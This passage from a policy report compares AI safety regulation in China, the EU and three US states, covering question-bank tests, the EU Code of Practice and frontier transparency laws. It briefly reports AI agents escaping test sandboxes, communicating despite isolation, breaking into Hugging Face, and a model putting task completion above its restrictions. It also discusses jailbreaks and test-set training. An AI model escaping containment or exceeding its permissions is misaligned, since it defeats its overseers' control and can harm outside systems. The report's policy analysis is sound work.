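The test therefore measures the overall rate well. It will almost never pass a model at 85% or fail one at 95%, and luck matters only within a couple of points of the pass mark. The second check makes the test stricter: if the two samples were independent and people and software judged equally well, the model at 88% would pass both less than once in a thousand times. These figures apply only if the bank is much larger than the sample. With the minimum bank of 2,000 questions, the sample covers half the bank, and a model that always gave the same answers and failed 12% of the bank would pass one check only about 0.4% of the time.

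Other features of the test make it easier to pass. The standard does not limit the number of attempts, and a model at 88% that drew a fresh sample ten times from a large bank would have roughly a one-in-four chance of passing a given check at least once. A bigger problem is that the standard encourages providers to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then test it again, but no clause keeps those questions out of the final assessment. A model trained on the test questions may score 97% and still do much worse when users word the same requests differently.

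The 90% mark also applies to all the risks combined. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only the minimum of 20 on privacy, a model could reveal private information in response to all 20 and lose about one percentage point. An answer that mildly insults people from one province counts as much as one that helps someone poison a neighbour.

A perfect score would not rule out rare failures. If a model fails on a share *f* of questions, the chance that it answers 1,000 questions without a failure is (1 − *f*)^1,000, which is about 5% when *f* is 0.3%. A clean run of 1,000 therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. A chatbot that answered 10 million questions a day with a 0.3% failure rate would give 30,000 bad answers daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million questions without a failure.

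These numbers don't measure harm directly. Most users never ask questions like those in the bank, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower. It is probably higher for someone seeking dangerous help, who will rephrase a request many times. The assessment can show that a model usually gives acceptable answers to known types of question, which is useful to know about a product with millions of users, but it can't rule out a rare and severe failure. A larger sample of the same questions wouldn't solve this problem, because the severe cases may involve requests that nobody thought to put in the bank.

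### Political control and general safety

Like the filing rules, the assessment combines political control with general protection. CSET's introduction to the TC260 translation separates internationally recognised risks, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, from those specific to China's censored internet, such as answers about the country's political system and history.

Political control is the smaller part of the assessment, measured by the minimum number of questions required for each risk. Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Together they account for 150 of the 1,130 required questions, while discrimination accounts for 450. Terrorism, violence and obscenity are in the same group as subversion, but most governments would want a chatbot to avoid promoting them.

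These counts understate the political part. The minimum number of keywords for each risk in the "core values" group is twice that for each kind of discrimination, and there is no minimum for privacy or copyright. Providers can choose the remaining 870 questions in the question bank, and those that expect officials to ask about politics will prepare for it. Nine of the 13 required topics in the bank of questions that a model should answer concern China. The model has to discuss these topics, and an answer that harms the national image fails. This is harder than refusing to answer, and it gives the authorities some influence over what the model says as well as what it leaves out.

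Because the assessment has a single pass mark, outsiders cannot tell from a filing number whether a model was strong on privacy and weak on politics or the reverse. The assessment covers bias and data leaks, but the number gives a foreign buyer only weak evidence about either.

### Risks that the 31 categories leave out

Chinese officials now publicly warn of dangers that the standard has no category for. In September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration, warned that some of the most advanced models had broken out of test environments and gained access to outside systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Wang also said that as AI moves from answering questions to performing tasks, the risk shifts from harmful content to autonomous action.

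A question-and-answer test is poorly suited to this kind of risk. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can produce a harmless final report after deleting files it had no permission to touch. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist at the Chinese testing company Fangcun AI, similarly said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that harm can arise at any stage of a task, not only in its output. Fangcun's own assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 found large safety improvements, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing the task over following restrictions. Fangcun benefits from such warnings because it sells safety services, but the regulator's account is consistent with them.

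Outsiders can see little of the testing that Chinese companies do. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results out by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The other models may still have been tested, since companies submit filing assessments to officials and need not publish them. SemiAnalysis also concluded that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess risks that grow with a model's capability. Tests for such dangerous capabilities are more common in the American and British systems.

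A planned national standard on the basic safety of agent applications would have a different status, because it would be mandatory. The Standardization Administration added it to its plan in late July 2026, according to the weekly bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Companies would have to comply with it whether or not their service needed a filing.

### Companion chatbots

China has since added a separate assessment for services that imitate a person. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that five departments, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules on these services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules cover AI that simulates a human personality and offers the public continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners and AI counselling. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), they do not cover ordinary customer-service bots,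 question-answering tools or office assistants.

Han Kun lists the occasions on which a provider must assess its service and send the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration:

- when it launches such a service or adds human-like functions to an existing one;
- when new technology changes the service substantially;
- when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
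- when the service may put national security or the public interest at risk;
- in other cases that the authorities specify.

Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, gives the same user numbers and confirms that the report is due both before launch and when a service reaches the threshold. Reaching either number is enough, so a service with 150,000 active users and 400,000 accounts would have to report, and so would one with 1 million accounts but few active users.

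The dangers here differ from those in the question bank. Providers may not aim to replace users' social contacts, control them psychologically or make them dependent. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, check ages at registration or activation, and never offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. Dependence develops over weeks of conversation in which every reply may look kind and harmless, so a sample of 1,000 separate answers would be of little use in detecting it.

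The user threshold partly makes up for this by triggering an assessment when there is real use to examine. Suppose a companion service does serious harm to one user in 10,000. A trial with 500 people would have about a 5% chance of including at least one such case. Among 100,000 active users there would be about ten, and the provider could find them if it kept records and looked. Whether providers look hard enough depends on what officials require in the report.

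The draft rules would also have required app stores to check a service's security assessment and filing status, and provincial offices to review assessment reports every year, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The app store check is an easy way to catch a provider that skips the assessment, though it cannot reveal a poor one.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

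On 13 July 2026, a research centre of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help create a safety benchmark for large models (Richard Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark would measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It would cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, which the centre helped draft, so it probably reuses that standard's list.

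The planned system would use a new method that combines human supervision with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", which bombards a program with many varied or malformed inputs to see what breaks. It is also meant to curb jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Automated testing could run far more than 1,000 questions and include the rephrased requests that a fixed question bank misses. The centre justified the project by saying that current frameworks no longer meet the needs of safety governance.

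A shared benchmark would also let officials and customers compare models, which they cannot do while every provider writes its own questions. But developers can train on the questions once they know them, so the centre would have to keep part of the test secret or renew it often. Because the Cyberspace Administration runs the filing system, a good score on the industry ministry's test would not replace the security assessment unless the two authorities agreed to accept it.

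## The European Union's notification duty and code of practice

A company that trains a very large model must notify the European Commission, but it can launch in the European Union without a filing number or any other permission. Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act list the provider's duties but don't specify how to meet them. Article 55, for example, requires a provider to test for serious risks but sets no equivalent of China's 90% pass mark or 2,000-question bank. The methods are in a code of practice that outside experts wrote after the Act became law, and technical standards are supposed to provide them later.

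### Telling the Commission

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and Article 52 sets the procedure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text. Providers usually know this before the model meets the condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, explains that developers plan training and allocate the compute in advance.

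The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier arithmetic needed 2.4 × 10^25 operations over about 56 days, so it would pass 10^25 on day 24. Its developer would know this from the compute budget, perhaps before training began. The two-week notification period would start then, so the Commission can learn of a model months before anyone can test it.

The notification must include the information that shows the model meets the condition, along with any arguments against the classification. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

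A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months and only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. A company designated on 10 January could first ask on 10 July. If the Commission upheld the designation on 10 October, the company could not ask again until 10 April.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no date for the first list. Unlike China's list, which shows the services that officials have allowed to launch, this one would show the models powerful enough to face the extra duties.

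### What every provider owes

Four duties apply to all general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, under the European Commission's *Article 53*. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
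- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template.

The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model submits nothing to the Commission before launch, but it must have its documentation ready in case someone asks. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

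Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This affects Chinese developers, because Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese model is above the EU's threshold. The provider of a model that size on the EU market must meet all the duties, even if anyone can download the model.

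### The added duties

Under *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

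The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad. It covers actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), so two careful companies could test for different things and both believe they had complied.

All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 for new models and will gain it in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

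### Who wrote the Code of Practice and who signed it

The EU institutions added the idea of a code to the AI Act late, during closed negotiations. The idea seems to come from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed mandatory self-regulation instead. The final Act sets binding duties and provides for a voluntary code that explains how to meet them.

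Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reports that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on the safety chapter, with six vice chairs. The Act required the Code by 2 May 2025, but the experts delivered it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

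The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters help any provider meet Article 53, and the safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories. Those five companies were still on it, so the companies no longer listed were presumably smaller. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

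### The framework and the model report

Under the safety chapter, each signatory commits to producing two documents. The framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models, and the model report describes how it applies that process to one model.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the chapter measure by measure. A signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards where they are not. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.

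The company decides whether a risk is acceptable using risk tiers that it defines in advance. Each tier must be measurable and based on what the model can do. For example, one tier might begin when a model gives a novice substantial help with making a known biological weapon. The framework must set out the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the company expects a model to reach the next one. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until better safeguards reduce the risk.

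The framework also lists "trigger points". These are points in a model's life, chosen by the company, at which it runs additional, lighter tests. A company might choose a certain amount of training compute, or the moment when the model gains access to new tools. Kyrychenko and colleagues misread trigger points as compute thresholds that bring extra legal duties.

The model report describes the model, documents the tests and safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes any reports from outside evaluators. Signatories must normally use independent evaluators, unless they cannot find a qualified one or can show the model is as safe as another that has already gone through the process.

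The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such specifications. The specification covers the topics the model should refuse to help with. In the EU, the provider writes and explains its own list of these topics, while in China the national standard sets the risks that a model's refusals must cover.

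Suppose that a developer notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to launch on 1 September.

| Date | What the developer does under the Code |
|---|---|
| By 29 March | Confirms its framework, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before launch |
| Within five business days of confirming it | Gives the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| By 1 September | Gives the AI Office the model report, or an interim one if the AI Office accepts a delay of up to 15 business days |
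| Every 12 months, or sooner if needed | Reviews the framework and sends any update within five business days |
| After a serious incident | Reports within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, and within 15 days at most for other serious harm |

The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve either document. If officials read the model report on 1 September and find it unconvincing, they have to use the Commission's enforcement powers against a model that is already on sale.

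Much of this material stays confidential. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the official safety chapter, requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets in what it receives. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries only when needed to reduce risk, and not for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

### How companies' frameworks score

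The Code leaves a lot to each company, so the quality of their safety frameworks matters. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks that 12 developers had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and included supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with each score.

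Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. An imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, a figure called the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |

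The ceiling is more informative than the median, because a company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap between the two is widest in governance, where only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in any detail and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet listed, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Many wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions such as pausing development. Some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

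These low scores have limits as evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments, so a company could score well by making promises it ignores, or badly by writing little about careful work. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. The benchmark comes largely from SaferAI's own earlier work. Most of the frameworks began as voluntary documents before the Code existed. Signatories' current versions may be better, and the AI Office sees more of them than the public does.

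The study is still useful as a list of what the AI Office should look at first. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers and a search for unlisted risks, which are among the weakest points in the scores. Both Anthropic and Cohere have signed the Code, so a signature alone is little evidence of the quality of a company's framework.

Even a company that fixes these faults chooses its own limit, so a tier can be measurable and still too lenient. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published an example framework that marks which parts come from the Code. METR had to interpret some of those parts. For instance, the Code calls for a "high-level description" of a company's processes, and METR had to decide how much detail that meant.

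### Objections from industry and civil society

Companies mostly complained about the burden. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that they had attacked the EU's digital rules as too heavy for months before the Code came out. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach.

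Kaplan's complaint is strongest on the code's details, since Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, forecasts or a five-day deadline. But a company that dislikes these provisions can comply with the Act another way, and the Act itself requires companies to test models and reduce risks.

A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the provider compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. Meta may therefore have to compare its measures with the Code even without signing it. xAI has to show alternative means of compliance for transparency and copyright.

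Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained in April 2025 that big model providers had better access to the drafters of the code of practice than civil society did. In July, organisations of authors, publishers and musicians said the Code did not protect their work.

The list of required risks can also be criticised for omitting discrimination. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave "harmful discrimination" as an example of a systemic risk, but discrimination is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A company therefore considers it only if its own search for risks identifies it. The experts concentrated on catastrophic dangers, for which companies already had some tests. That is defensible for a first version, but it leaves the more common harms to the companies'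 judgement.

The lack of publicity is a bigger weakness, in my view of the evidence above, than the choice of risks.

Stelling and colleagues could compare 12 companies only because those companies had published their frameworks. Under the Code, a company can send the full text of its framework to the AI Office and publish nothing, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the comparison.

### The Code, the guidelines and harmonised standards

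Three kinds of text explain how to comply with the Act, and news reports often mix them up.

| | Code of Practice | Commission guidelines | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts, with the AI Office organising the work | The Commission | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| What it answers | How can a provider meet its duties? | Which models count, who is a provider, and what counts as placing a model on the market? | Which technical requirements satisfy the law? |
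| Legal effect | A provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance | None that binds; it explains how the Commission reads the Act | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |

The Code came out on 10 July 2025, the guidelines on 18 July and the template for training summaries on 24 July, according to *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government list. Providers' duties began nine days after the template came out.

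In a dispute, the law presumes that a provider following a harmonised standard complies, and the Commission has to show otherwise. Following the Code gives a provider good evidence of compliance but no such presumption. Some summaries of the Code get this wrong, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, settled the point by stating in its preamble that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

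In practice the gap is smaller, because the European Commission (2025) has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code when it enforces the rules against them. However, the Commission could change this policy more easily than a legal presumption.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", which appeared in the original Article 56 as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. That power could have made the Code much stronger. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Under *Article 56* as amended, it can still write its own common rules if it finds the Code inadequate.

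### When the standards are late

The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, depend on harmonised standards much more than the rules for general-purpose models do. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. The Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit. For AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, it moved the date to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

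Besides the standards, lawmakers blamed delays in issuing guidance, setting up national authorities and preparing "common specifications", which the Commission can write itself when standards are missing. Such a fallback power is therefore of little use unless officials start using it well before the deadline.

The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. They relied on a code with a statutory deadline, written by a small group, and on a single enforcer, the Commission. The rules for high-risk systems depended on many standards and on an authority in every member state. This suggests that a quick, provisional text can keep a law on schedule, although the Code was ten weeks late and covers far fewer companies than the high-risk rules.

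The delay also has a lasting effect on which systems the law covers. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit is enough to qualify, so a company that sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years. Before the Omnibus, the cut-off would have been August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

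When standards are late, any legislature that relies on them faces the same choice. If it keeps the law's start date, companies have to comply without knowing how. If it ties the date to the standards, as the Commission proposed in November 2025, the committees that write them gain influence over when the law begins, and the regulated companies often sit on those committees. Parliament and the Council chose new fixed dates, which are predictable but may have to move again if the standards are still not finished.

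China avoided a formal delay by examining models before its assessment method was ready, but this created uncertainty for companies. A legislature that prefers to postpone can at least limit the harm by keeping the original cut-off for existing products, so that a late standard does not also exempt more products.

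## Registration, published safety frameworks and audits in American states

Laws in California, New York and Illinois make each large AI developer write and publish its own safety rules, so these states did not have to wait for technical standards. The developer must follow those rules, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments. No official approves a model before release. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, but the registration covers the company and its owners, not its models.

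### Three laws from one template

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report became the basis for the less demanding SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noticed a similar shift from liability to transparency in bills in New York and Michigan.

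California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some descriptions still reflect the earlier version. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for example, mentions a duty to audit, which the amended Act does not contain. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

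The three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. They define it as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes discrimination by a hiring tool, however many applicants it affects.

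The statutes compared below are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with two duties a year later |
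| Published framework | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | As in California, from 2028 |
| Transparency report for each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency accepts |
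| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and, for incidents, the attorney general too |

### The framework and the transparency report

A framework must explain how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it weighs those safeguards before release. The company chooses the capability thresholds. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company, such as the model getting around its overseers.

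A company must follow the framework it publishes, including any promises that used to be voluntary, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The company can still change the framework. If it raises a risk threshold, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, but the laws set no waiting period before it can release a model under the new threshold.

A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must state basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers can publish the report on the day of release and include it in a system card, the technical document many already issue with a model.

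Companies may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The public gets at least a redacted framework, which the EU's Code does not guarantee. However, none of the three laws requires companies to send officials a fuller version.

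### What counts as a critical incident

All three laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

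If a company's staff learn enough at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 to believe that a reportable incident has happened, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and its report to California is due by 16 March. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours in all three states to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. A company that operates nationally will probably write one report to meet the shortest deadline.

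The definition is narrow enough to miss some alarming events. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, describes a July 2026 episode in which OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, with some safeguards off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If an incident like this injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage, only the fourth category can apply. The company would have to decide whether its agents had "deceived" it or merely exploited a gap in its defences, and whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and it could defend either answer to each question.

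The summaries of risk from internal use may reveal some of what incident reports miss. Companies send them to the state in confidence, and they cover unreleased models. But they contain only what each company's own assessors looked for.

### When the Illinois law and its audit begin

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Reports give different starting dates because the law starts in stages. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives 2028 as the effective date, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes two waves, in 2027 and 2028. The statute confirms the two stages, with the Act taking effect on 1 January 2027, including its provisions on registration, incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblower protection. Publishing a framework becomes compulsory on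 1 January 2028.

The audit duty also begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company must then hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. It must give the auditor access to the unredacted versions of its published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary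 and a redacted copy.

The audit covers the company's compliance with the Act, including whether it followed its own framework. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the promised tests were good enough or whether the model is safe.

Gadget Review reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards". The complaint has some basis, because auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which financial auditors developed over decades, and frontier AI safety has nothing as settled. The two developers' support shows that they find the law acceptable, but it is weak evidence that the law will change what they do, since both already publish safety frameworks.

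### Registering in New York

The original RAISE Act defined the companies it covered by their spending on compute. The amendments replaced this with the revenue test, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office, according to the National Law Review. That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, as WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The Ukrainian site Finance.ua reports that Gilman was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a compliance software company, and that the state budget for carrying out the Act is $10.4 million.

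Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. Companies can wait until the end of December to register because the Act has no force before 1 January 2027, although Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) described registration as compulsory from November. From 1 January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The Paypers lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

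The company submits a statement with:

- its name and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each New York office;
- if it or its ultimate parent is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years;
- if it or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, anyone who owns half or more of it;
- three contacts who can answer questions from officials.

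A large developer also pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. If the state split the full $10.4 million equally among eight companies, each would owe $1.3 million, about 0.25% of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large". The Act sets "pro rata" shares without specifying how to calculate them, so the largest companies may pay more.

The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of registered developers. The contact details are the only information the Act bars it from publishing, so the list could also name the owners of privately held companies.

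This form of registration resembles a licence in that operating without it is unlawful. But the Act gives DIGIT no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement, and the statement does not describe any model. A New York registrant that has published the required documents can release its next model the same day, while a Chinese provider must wait for its filing number.

### What DIGIT can still require

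DIGIT can adopt rules to carry out the Act. The statute lists possible subjects, including follow-up information after incidents and sending frameworks to the office. At present a company only has to publish its framework on its website. DIGIT also designs the registration form, which must contain "all the information required by the office", so it could add questions about models without new legislation. China's filing system also grew one requirement at a time.

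DIGIT could probably not make companies wait for approval, because the extra requirements that the Act mentions concern reporting and publication. Its power is also limited because the statute sets the revenue and compute thresholds. Hochul has said that the state could also require a "kill switch", which would let someone isolate or shut down a model that had gone out of control (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a requirement would probably need a new law.

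Davis Wright Tremaine says the Department of Financial Services may seek a leading role in AI, as it has in cybersecurity regulation. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, The Paypers reports. The RAISE Act gives neither body a right to inspect models, so unless the state adds that right, the centre will depend on public versions or companies' cooperation. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

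### The case for disclosure

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, John Bailey compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The burden on the largest developers is low, since they already write most of the documents and never have to delay a finished model while an official reviews them. California's legislature also said that the public and policymakers need better evidence about frontier AI, and that a standard reporting duty would make less forthcoming companies disclose as much as the others.

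Disclosure works only if someone can find out when a company lies or breaks its framework, and California relies heavily on employees for this. If staff who assess or manage safety risks report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority, the company may not punish them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. An employee who sues over a dismissal only has to show that whistleblowing probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

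These protections cover only employees whose work involves the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in the advertising department who noticed a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar rules and also amended its general whistleblower statute to protect any employee who discloses a breach of the Act in good faith. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so the state's officials will probably depend more on what companies choose to report.

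Courts can also enforce the reporting and framework duties, but only the attorney general can bring a case. A person harmed by a model cannot sue under any of the three laws for a missing or false report, though other laws may allow a claim.

### A weak plan can still be lawful

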